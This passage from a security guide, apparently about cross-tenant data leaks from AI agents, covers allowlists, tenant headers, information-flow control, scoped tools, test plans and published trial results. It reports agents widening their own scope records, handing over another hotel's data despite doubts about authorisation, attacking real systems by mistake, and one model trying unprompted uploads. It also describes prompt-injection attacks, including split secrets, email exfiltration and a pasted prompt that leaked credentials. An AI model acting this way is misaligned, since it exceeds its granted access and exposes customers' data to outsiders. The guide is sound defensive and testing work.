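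Anthropic's version fits the Cowork case better. *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header that covers API keys as well as sign-ins, so Anthropic's servers can reject an outsider's key. The customer's proxy can add the header outside the virtual machine, where a program running inside can't alter it. The feature is available only to organisations on certain plans, and it doesn't cover messages people send to Claude in Slack. OpenAI offers a similar header that limits which ChatGPT workspaces people can use.

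The proxy must overwrite any value that a request already contains for any of these headers. Otherwise, a program in the sandbox could write its own list of permitted organisations. Anthropic tells administrators to overwrite its header on every request, and Google suggests a proxy rule that prevents users from inserting their own.

### Policies that check who owns the resource

A header that controls sign-ins doesn't stop a permitted account from using someone else's resources. Data Center Knowledge's *Multi-Tenant and Cross-Tenant Threats in Google Cloud and Beyond* points out that a company's own account can still exchange data with a hostile customer's part of the same cloud.

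Google Cloud has a separate header for this purpose, in which the company's proxy lists the permitted organisations. Google's servers check that one of these organisations owns the requested resource. They refuse access to an outsider's storage area even if the outsider has given the company's account permission to use it. The feature works only for services that Google lists as supported, so the company has to check that the services it uses are included.

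AWS lets customers write the same condition into their access policies. Its example is a developer who sets up a private storage area that accepts the developer's work account. A policy on the company's accounts can forbid them from using any resource outside the company's organisation. The policy has no effect on an outsider's key, because the company doesn't manage the account that key belongs to.

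A policy on the network connection can cover both cases. AWS calls this connection a *VPC endpoint*, and its policy can require that the caller and the resource both belong to the company:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-vendor",
    "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-vendor"
  }
}
```

AWS refuses a request through this connection if either value differs or is missing. The policy applies only to requests that use the connection, so the sandbox must have no other way to reach AWS.

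Such a strict rule usually needs exceptions, because some AWS services read from storage that AWS owns, and a company may exchange files with a partner. For a partner, AWS recommends checking the account number as well as the storage name. With both checks, AWS will refuse the request if the partner deletes the storage area and a stranger registers the same name. The support company gave its own storage entry an early expiry date because of this risk, but an ownership check would remove the risk without waiting for a review.

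The table shows how four controls, each used alone at an approved host, would treat the remaining ways out:

| Control | Outsider's ready-made key or token | Company's account, outsider's resource | No credential, outsider's resource | Company's account, company's public page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that replaces every credential | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Microsoft's header, added by a proxy | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
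| Google Cloud's organisation header | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| AWS network policy with both conditions | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes data perimeter policies as coarse-grained controls that don't replace detailed permissions. They can keep the support company's files inside the company, but A's and B's files both count as the company's, so the session check still has to separate them.

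### What the receiving service can tell

The same confusion between a host and its customers can arise at the service that receives a request. Suppose the support company's engineers start using Claude Tag and want it to search tickets. Claude Tag can't connect to a service that is reachable only on a private network, so the company would have to make its ticket service reachable from the internet. The company could then accept requests only from Anthropic's addresses.

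Anthropic's *Network requirements* gives a range of 2,048 addresses for this purpose. Anthropic's services share the range, and customers can't get separate addresses. A rule that admits traffic from this range therefore keeps out most of the internet, but it can't distinguish the support company's agent from another Anthropic customer's.

The ticket service has to use the credential on each request to make that distinction. If somebody steals the credential and can send requests from Anthropic's network, the address rule offers no protection, so a key-bound token would be safer. The address rule is still useful as a second barrier because it stops a thief elsewhere on the internet from using the stolen credential.

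### When host, credential and session are all correct

Some leaks remain even after the company checks the host, the credential, the resource's owner and the session. The agent may be using access it should have, but for the wrong purpose.

Email is the clearest example. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, injected text can make the agent send private data in a plausible-looking message. The allowlist would have to include the company's mail server, and the proxy would add the company's credential to the harmful message as it would to any other.

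Limiting the agent to the user's own address is safer, but Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a different product from Anthropic's, shows how this can fail. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent could email its own user without approval. A message could include images from outside servers, and opening the message could send those servers data, including links that let anyone download files from the user's storage without signing in. The recipient was correct, but nobody had limited what the user's mail program would load. Blocking outside images in the agent's messages would close that route.

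A coding agent can cause the same kind of leak through a public repository. Suppose one of the support company's programmers asks an agent to fix the export error and attaches A's log file. The agent copies some of the log into a test and saves the test to the company's public repository. The host is GitHub, the account is the programmer's and the company owns the repository, but anyone can now read part of A's log.

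The agent can also make a bad choice among the many actions a session permits. In a session for A, it might send a complaint about a manager to that manager instead of to the personnel department. Both are at A, so a check on the tenant allows either recipient. This can happen without an attacker, because models sometimes misunderstand what the user wants.

Logs may not reveal these leaks. Anthropic notes that after injected text causes one, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Preventing them requires considering what the data is, where it came from and why the agent is sending it.

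### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. Two 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES, apply it to agents. Both record where a piece of data came from and who may read it, and ordinary code outside the model decides where the data may go.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes how CaMeL works. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second extracts values from untrusted text but can't give instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

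Separating the models isn't enough without those labels. Injected text can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the data that a planned step uses. If the plan is to find an address in an email and send a report there, an attacker can get the report just by supplying the address.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent decide on its next step as it works. It uses one label for who may read the data and another for whether the source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the stricter label. If $S(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then

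$$S(xy) = S(x) \cap S(y).$$

For example, staff at A and the support company's engineers may read A's ticket, but only the engineers may read an internal note about a security flaw. Only the engineers may read a reply that draws on both. If $R$ is the set of people who can read a channel, the system sends data $x$ through it only if

$$R \subseteq S(x).$$

FIDES would therefore block the agent from sending that reply to the user at A. It would also block the agent from putting A's log in a public repository, because $R$ would then include everyone. The other rule is that an action with serious consequences must not depend on untrusted data, so the content of a web page can't determine whether the agent sends an email.

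Applied simply, these rules soon bring the agent to a halt. Customers write the tickets, so the tickets are untrusted, and reading one would stop the agent from sending anything afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding such text from the main model. Suppose that a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague. The agent's calls look roughly like this:

```text
emails  = read_emails(number = 3)
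summary = query_llm("Summarise these", emails)
send_message(to = colleague, message = summary)
```

The main model sees only the names `emails` and `summary`. A separate model with no tools reads the messages and writes the summary. The colleague's name comes from the user's request, so text in the emails can't change who receives the message, but it can still make the summary false or add a harmful link to it.

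Sometimes the main model needs an answer from the hidden text before it can continue. FIDES can restrict that answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, which carries only one bit. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because one bit can't contain new instructions. But a wrong answer can still do harm, for example if the question is whether to approve a refund, so the company should allow such answers only where an error would do little damage.

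Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks and injection attacks for agents. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the set. With the policies turned off, attacks succeeded against every design they tried, including FIDES, so hiding text alone wasn't enough. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. Without policies, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. These models date from 2024, and current ones may handle the hidden variables better.

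Costa and colleagues guarantee only that their labeling system controls direct flows of data. An outsider who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from its decisions, just as they might from its choice among approved URLs. Timing can also reveal information. A rule that stopped all such leaks would forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

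The labels also have to be correct. A policy for Copilot Cowork's emails might have listed the user as the inbox's only reader and omitted the servers that supply images. FIDES treats the user's own messages as trusted, so its rule about untrusted data wouldn't have stopped the pasted prompt that made Claude Code send out an employee's credentials. Its rule about readers could have, but only if someone had labelled the credentials as private.

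Because nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a model used, FIDES by default gives an answer the combined label of everything the model read. The agent may therefore refuse to send a harmless reply merely because it read the internal note earlier. *Operationalizing CaMeL* reports that some Python features make CaMeL's plans hard to analyse before they run. Researchers are still working on these designs. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan before it runs, and *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to an agent's shell.

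### A scope for each task

The support company can avoid some of these problems with narrower tools. Most of its agent's messages are replies to the user who asked the question. Instead of a general email tool, it can provide this one:

```text
send_reply(text)
```

The server takes the recipient from the session, just as it takes the tenant for a database query. Injected text can therefore change the reply but not who receives it. The server should also remove externally hosted images from the reply.

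The session can limit other actions by task. A session that answers questions needs to search tickets and read the manual, but not to delete tickets or post on the forum. In Claude Tag, an administrator can restrict a credential to certain paths and methods, for example so that the agent can read but not delete. Anthropic warns that these limits control which functions the agent can call, not which records those calls return. To limit the records, the administrator has to give the agent's account access to fewer folders or projects.

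Claude Tag sets access by Slack channel, so everyone in a channel can use the same connected services through the agent. This is simple to manage, but access has to be broad enough for every task the channel handles, and there may be many kinds. An employee could also use the agent to read something their own account can't open.

Narrower scopes require someone to decide in advance what each task needs. The company can do this for a few common tasks, such as answering a question or closing a ticket. It's much harder for a general assistant, whose user may ask for something new halfway through a conversation. Like the tenant, the scope should come from a menu or the user's request, before the agent reads anything else.

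A scope also doesn't check whether an allowed action is sensible. The agent may need permission to write to both the manager and the personnel department at A, and it could still write to the wrong one.

### Confirming what goes out

For actions that are hard to undo, the company can have a person check the content first. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) advises cautious companies to turn off the "Always allow" option for Cowork's connectors, so users must approve each action. The user can then notice a mistake that no rule covers.

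The confirmation screen has to show the actual message, not the model's description of it. It should include the full text, every recipient and attachment, and whether the result will be public. The application should then send the exact copy the user approved, so the model can't change anything afterwards. If the text includes encoded data or an address that a person can't interpret, the application should refuse it, because the user couldn't properly check what they were approving.

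The main limit is reviewers' attention, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose the support agent sends 200 replies a day and one in 1,000 contains something it shouldn't. A person who checked every reply would see a bad one about once every five days, and many reviewers would miss it.

The support company should therefore let the agent send ordinary replies to the session's own user without confirmation. It can reserve confirmation for rarer cases, such as a message to a new recipient or a public post. The person who confirms should be able to judge the content. A user at A may know whether a colleague should see a ticket, but probably can't tell whether a log file contains a password.

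## Testing the controls, and what published trials found

The support company now has rules for destinations, sessions, records and outgoing messages. One wrong setting can disable any of them, often with no visible sign, so the company tests them all before real customers use the agent. Most of these tests don't need a model, because a script can send the requests that a misled model might send. Both checks are deterministic, so they should treat a request the same way whether a script or a model sends it. Trials with real models measure how often an agent tries something it shouldn't.

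### Marked records for two invented customers

The company makes a copy of its system with the production settings and adds two fake customers to stand in for A and B. It puts a unique random marker in each of their tickets, files and saved notes. If one of B's markers appears in a session for A, the company knows which record leaked.

Some of the records should be deliberately hard to filter correctly. A's and B's tickets describe the export error in almost the same words, so a search by meaning without a tenant filter will probably return both. One of A's tickets links to a contact who belongs to B, which tests the filter on joined tables, and one ticket has no tenant.

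The company also sets up a web server and a domain with its own name server, and leaves both off the allowlist. If any traffic reaches either of them, the test has failed, whether or not the traffic contains a marker. Markers alone aren't enough because a secret can leak in pieces. In half of their runs, Lan and colleagues used pages with instructions for the agent to split a secret into four parts and send each in a separate request. Searching the traffic for the whole secret would have missed the leak.

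Test injections can reach agents outside the test. When staff at Anthropic discussed a working injection prompt in the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread to show whether an agent had picked up the prompt. The support company should therefore keep its hostile test pages out of the real manual and ticket database.

### Requests that must pass and requests that must fail

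Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, a guide to Microsoft's Foundry service for running agents, recommends testing a permitted call as well as one that the policy should deny. For the support agent, the list might begin like this:

| Request | Correct result | Where to find the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page of the manual | The page arrives | Proxy log |
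| Search for "export error" as users at A and B at the same moment | Each user gets only their own firm's tickets | Ticket server's log and the answers each user received |
| Open A's uploaded log file in A's session | The file opens | Storage log |
| Fetch a page from the outside test server, by name and by numeric address | Refused | Proxy log, and no visit in the test server's log |
| Fetch an approved page that redirects to the test server | Refused at the redirect | The same two logs |
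| Look up a name in the outside test domain | No answer | No query in that domain's name-server log |
| Upload to the approved storage host with an outside account's key | Refused | Proxy log and the outside account's storage |
| Ask for B's ticket by number in A's session | "Not found" | Ticket server's log |
| Present A's session identifier with B's token | "Not found" | Session server's log |

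Each tool's environment has its own allowlist, so the company runs the network tests inside each one. It also repeats the name lookup on the host machine. In the closed network that Mikhalev tested, both the container and its host could look up outside names.

A test that a server refuses bad credentials needs a matching test that it accepts a valid one, because a server that refused everybody would pass the first test. Baig and colleagues tried seven missing, altered or expired credentials against their deployed hotel system, and the server refused all seven. They acknowledge that they did not try a valid credential.

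### Missing and malformed scopes

The session's scope needs its own tests, because a filter that receives a damaged scope might apply no restriction at all. Baig and colleagues gave their system an empty list of hotels and then a scope that wasn't valid data, and got no rows in either case. They also tried a list with one valid hotel number and two junk values, which returned no rows either. But the test user had no data under the valid number, so this result doesn't show whether the system kept that number or dropped it. If the support company tries `["A", null]`, it should use an A that has tickets.

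In the company's design, the session check accepts any scope within the user's entitlement. An empty scope is within every entitlement, so a call with an empty scope passes the check, and only the database filter below it keeps the agent from reading any data. The company can refuse outright any call with a missing or malformed scope, because that means something has damaged the session record.

A test can also be useless because of a mistake in its code. An earlier version of Baig and colleagues' checks recorded a fixed verdict instead of computing one from the returned rows, so it could never report a failure. The support company can catch such mistakes by deliberately breaking each control in the test copy. If it removes the tenant filter, for example, one of B's markers should appear in A's session and the test should fail.

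### Verdicts from logs

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did, because a model may leave things out or describe them wrongly. Baig and colleagues based every verdict in their trials on the tool server's log, and Lan and colleagues counted the requests that reached a collecting server.

If the test server's log is empty, either the proxy refused the request or the agent never sent one. In the second case, the test did not exercise the proxy. The company should count a refusal only if the proxy's log contains the attempt and nothing reached the test server. For the same reason, Baig and colleagues recorded attempts separately from leaks.

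A log can also attribute a call to the wrong session. Baig and colleagues' server filed each call under the session named in the credential it received. When one agent used another's credential, the server logged its calls under the other agent's session, and Claude seemed at first to have obeyed an injection in a trial where it had leaked nothing. Comparing the times of the calls revealed the mistake. The support company's log should therefore record the sandbox or connection that made each call, as well as the session, the scope in force and the owner of every record returned.

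### Settings that only appear to block

An agent can sometimes reach the network even when its configuration file forbids all network access. Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, describes two such failures from tests on Ubuntu Linux. Both involved systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux computers. Its `IPAddressDeny=` setting is supposed to block network addresses, and `PrivateNetwork=` to give a service its own network with no outside connection. Bartlett applied them to services running under an ordinary user's account. The test agent reached the internet both times, and only one setting left a line in the system's journal.

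*Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --userscopes* (Farblos, 2022) quotes a likely reason for the first failure from the systemd mailing list. The address filter relies on eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel that only privileged processes can use. An ordinary user's service manager lacks that privilege.

Bartlett's firewall had the opposite problem and blocked legitimate traffic. Its rule accepted traffic from every user except the agent. The rule blocked the agent and passed every test, but the kernel sends some closing packets that belong to no user, so it also refused the last packets of everyone else's connections. It stayed in place for about six hours, and the fault showed up only in the kernel's log. Testing the agent alone would not have found the fault, so the company should also watch the other programs on the machine.

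InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, the full guide behind these tests, used an ordinary program in place of a model. That is enough to test whether the operating system blocks a connection, whichever program opens it. Bartlett advises making one request from inside the agent's environment before trusting the configuration.

Some products have a trial mode that is easy to mistake for enforcement. Imam's sample policy for Foundry contains these lines:

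```json
"egressPolicy": {
  "mode": "Audit",
  "defaultAction": "Deny"
}
```

The policy starts in audit mode, which is for observing calls, so `Deny` alone does not mean that the service refuses unlisted hosts. Imam tests the refusal later, in "Enforced" mode. Foundry separately allows the platform's own traffic, so even an enforced policy doesn't close every connection. As of September 2026, the feature was a preview that Microsoft did not intend for production use.

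A statement in the prompt is even weaker evidence that a control works. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes incidents in which a misconfiguration left Claude with internet access, despite a statement in the prompt that it had none. While looking for a secret in a security exercise, Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. One test request from that environment would have exposed the open connection.

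### Trials with and without a tenant argument

Once the company's scripts confirm that the checks work, trials with models can show how often an agent would run into them. Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials on eight models to test whether removing the tenant argument, the first step in their database design, changes what an agent can read. In each trial, the agent worked on a task for one hotel, though its user was entitled to three. The agent held no database credentials, so the tools were supposed to be its only route to the data.

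The trials compared three setups. In the first, the tool took a hotel argument, which the server checked against the user's entitlement. In the second, the tool had no hotel argument. The third used the first tool and added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. A trial counted as a leak if the agent received a row from a hotel other than the one in the task. Because the user was entitled to see all three hotels, these leaks breached the task's scope rather than the user's entitlement.

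The most informative request contained nothing suspicious. The user said that they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures for another hotel. The results for that request were:

| Design | Models | Trials | Leaks through the tool | Other leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked hotel argument | All eight | 41 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | All eight | 56 | 0 | 12 |
| Checked argument and prompt rule | Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models | 33 | 0 | 0 |

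With the checked argument, agents tried to get the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time. In the other 15 trials, all with the three GPT-5.6 models, the agents declined. Several of the other agents said the user might not be authorised but handed over the figures anyway.

With the argument removed, the tool never accepted a call for another hotel. The 12 leaks in that row happened because agents changed a scope record that the test setup allowed them to write. In the deployed hotel system, a signed token holds the scope, and the server refused tokens that the researchers had widened without a valid signature. Removing the argument therefore protects other tenants only if the agent has no other way to alter its scope. The support company should add a test that confirms, by attempting the write, that a script in each tool's environment cannot write to the session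 store.

Baig and colleagues also tried two kinds of injected instruction, one styled as a system directive and one hidden in a guest's record. With the hotel argument present, 46 of 132 such trials leaked, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Leaks after a false directive | Leaks after a hidden note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
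| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Claude resisted all 26 injections, but it fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 trials with the ordinary request and no prompt rule. Its resistance to hostile text evidently didn't help it judge whether a normal-looking request went beyond the task. The two generations of OpenAI models responded to the directive in opposite ways, so a company that relied on a model's judgement could see its leak rate jump after a model change, even if its own code stayed the same.

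### What zero leaks in 33 trials means

The prompt rule and the missing argument both have a zero in the table, but the zeros mean different things. The prompt rule's zero is an estimate of how often agents disobey. If they disobey with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A rule that fails one time in 20 has about an 18% chance ($0.95^{33}$) of passing all 33 trials. If the support agent received 20 tempting requests a week, that rule would fail about once a week.

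Baig and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard method for turning a count into a range of plausible rates. With no failures in $n$ trials, its upper end at the 95% level is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

which is about 10% for 33 trials. Bringing it down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,800 trials without a leak. Even then the bound would apply only to the models, requests and wording in the trials, and a new model would require a new set.

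The zero result for the missing argument doesn't depend on the number of trials, because the tool's description has no field for a hotel and the server can't accept a call that names one. Baig and colleagues confirmed this by inspecting the descriptions. They also compared the server's decisions over both of the connection methods they used, in 27 combinations of design, tool and hotel. Such tests can find programming errors without needing to sample a model's behaviour. The guarantee still fails if the agent can change its scope elsewhere.

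Tests can easily miss very rare behaviour that a blocked network would still stop. According to InsiderLLM, the AI company Cohere caught a Qwen model trying to upload a test string to outside storage that nobody had mentioned. It did this in fewer than one call in 100,000. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 calls would have only about a 1% chance of including such an attempt. Cohere's sandbox had no route out, so the upload failed even though nobody had predicted it.

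The evidence for the prompt rule is also weaker than you would expect from 33 trials. Fifteen of them used GPT-5.6 models, which had declined the same request without the rule. The measured effect comes only from Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of the 18 with it. With 18 trials, the upper end of the interval for the leak rate under the rule is about 18%. Baig and colleagues didn't test the rule on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini, the models that had obeyed the most injections.

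The study also covers just one company's system, and the two smallest models had only four trials each. Where a tool has no hotel argument, an agent that would have requested another hotel's data cannot do so, and the log therefore undercounts such attempts. Only three of the 373 trials were harmless controls, far too few to tell whether removing the argument interferes with legitimate work.

### Silent Egress

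In February 2026, Lan and colleagues studied where an agent can send data. They put a secret, such as an API key, directly into the agent's context, then asked the agent to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

They placed the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and had the agent reach the page directly or through redirects and send the secret whole or in four parts. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, which the abstract gives as roughly 0.89. It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

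In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. A filter that read only the answer would have missed these leaks, because the agent sent the secret out in a web request. This is the best evidence in the four trials for using network logs to judge whether a secret leaked.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the combinations, about 99% of runs made contact when the instruction was to send the secret whole, and 77% when it was to send it in four parts. It is less clear how well splitting hides a leak. Lan and colleagues report finding sensitive data in the first request of 26.3% of the split runs, but in the first three requests of only 15.8%. By their definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first, so at least one is wrong.

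To compare defences, they ran one combination again, 30 times for each defence. Some of the results were:

| Defence | Runs that tried to send the secret | Runs in which it left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive words in the URL | 23.3% | 0% |
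| Filter for random-looking values in the URL | 0% | 0% |

Lan and colleagues introduce these runs as a way "to estimate the marginal value of common defenses", but the allowlist result is a measurement. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. However, the list held four exact domain names, and the researchers had chosen a destination that was clearly outside it. An exact comparison always rejects such a request, so the result mainly confirms that the code worked. The runs didn't test leaks through an approved host or measure how much legitimate work the list would block.

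The two filters' results are harder to explain. A filter that examines a request after the model has written it shouldn't change how often the model writes one, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values when the filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known about the filter. Another defence, which they call redirect detection, also stopped every leak, but one of its rules blocked any path containing the word "collect", and the paper's example attack sends the secret to a path with that name. These results are weak evidence for filtering by content.

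Lan and colleagues describe their setup as favourable to the attacker because the secret was in plain view and the instructions were minimal. They argue that stronger models might be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The GPT-5.6 and Claude results in Baig and colleagues' trials are evidence against this being generally true.

### NetInjectBench

The allowlist in *Silent Egress* blocked everything, but the test included no approved work that it could have disrupted. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well controls block attacks and how much they disrupt approved work. In each of its 130 scenarios, an agent that helps run a computer network reads a ticket, alert or log and chooses one tool. The text contains an injection in 80 scenarios and is harmless in 40. In the other 10, the correct action is an approved configuration change.

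They ran every scenario on three small models, with imitation tools that changed nothing real. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Unsafe actions in attacks | Approved changes that went through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| A second model call that judges the action | 10.0% | Not tested |
| "Static allowlist" | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
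| Check against the approval record | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Shayoni and colleagues use "allowlist" to mean something different from $D$. Their static allowlist blocks the one tool that changes a network's configuration, leaves the other five available, and has no list of destinations. The reduction from 82.5% to 5% therefore doesn't measure how well an endpoint allowlist stops data from leaving.

The static allowlist stopped all 30 approved changes because each needed the blocked tool. The remaining 5% unsafe rate came from 12 cases in which the agent used a permitted tool to read sensitive details of the network's layout. For that type of attack, the unsafe rate was 100% with or without the allowlist. The allowlist had no effect on harmless tasks, where 96.7% of the actions were useful either way.

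The last defence compares the proposed change with a record that injected text can't alter. It allows the change only if the record shows an approval, an open maintenance window, a request number and the same tool, device and patch as the change. This resembles the support company's session check, in which the server compares each read with a stored scope. In a separate test, the record check allowed 10 valid changes and blocked 90 that had one or two wrong details. Shayoni and colleagues stress that the record check depends on the record being correct, much as the session check depends on the right entitlement.

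The prompt's effect again varied by model. With safety instructions, the unsafe rate was 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B and 63.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each trial ended after a single tool call, so the benchmark doesn't test an agent that reads harmless content first and an injection later.

### The prompt that worked 24 times out of 25

Lan and colleagues hid their instructions in a web page, and Shayoni and colleagues put theirs in tickets, alerts and logs. In the internal Anthropic exercise described earlier, an employee pasted the instructions into Claude Code, which sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done so too.

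All 25 attempts used the same prompt, which worked in 24 of them. The Wilson interval for that success rate is about 80% to 99%, but it applies only to this prompt, and a different one might have failed every time. Anthropic recommends both a network limit and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach, but it reports no attempts with either switched on. The exercise therefore supports the need for such limits but doesn't test how well they work.

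### Comparing the four

| Trial | What the researchers changed | Leaks or unsafe actions without it | With it | Effect on approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Removed the hotel argument | 26 of 41 | 0 of 56 through the tool, 12 outside it | Only three harmless trials |
| Lan and colleagues | Added a domain allowlist | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Not measured |
| Shayoni and colleagues | Blocked one tool | 198 of 240 | 12 of 240 | Blocked 30 of 30 approved changes |
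| Anthropic | Nothing | 24 of 25 | Not run | Not measured |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other, because the trials used different attacks and counted different failures, such as reading another hotel's bookings, sending a key to a stranger or changing a router. In each of the first three trials, how much prompt instructions changed the failure rate depended heavily on the model or the wording, while a check outside the model stopped exactly the calls it covered.

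None of the four trials tested an endpoint allowlist and session binding together on one agent. None included an attack that used an outsider's account on an approved host, which is how Cowork's files got out, or a leak through name lookups. None checked whether answers reached the right person when two customers' requests arrived at once. All four measured single tasks in a test environment, not months of ordinary use in which allowlist entries go out of date and staff change.

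None of the trials included an attacker who studied the defence and kept adjusting. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An adaptive attacker can't make an exact comparison accept an unlisted host, but can search for an approved host that forwards data.

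For a company deciding what to build, the largest gap in the published trials is how much the controls disrupt legitimate work. Lan and colleagues' allowlist faced no legitimate requests, and Shayoni and colleagues' approved changes all needed the one tool they had blocked. The support company can measure this disruption in its first weeks of real use by counting refused requests and having someone judge how many the task needed. That count will miss customers who give up, so the company should also compare how many questions the agent resolved before and after it turned enforcement on.
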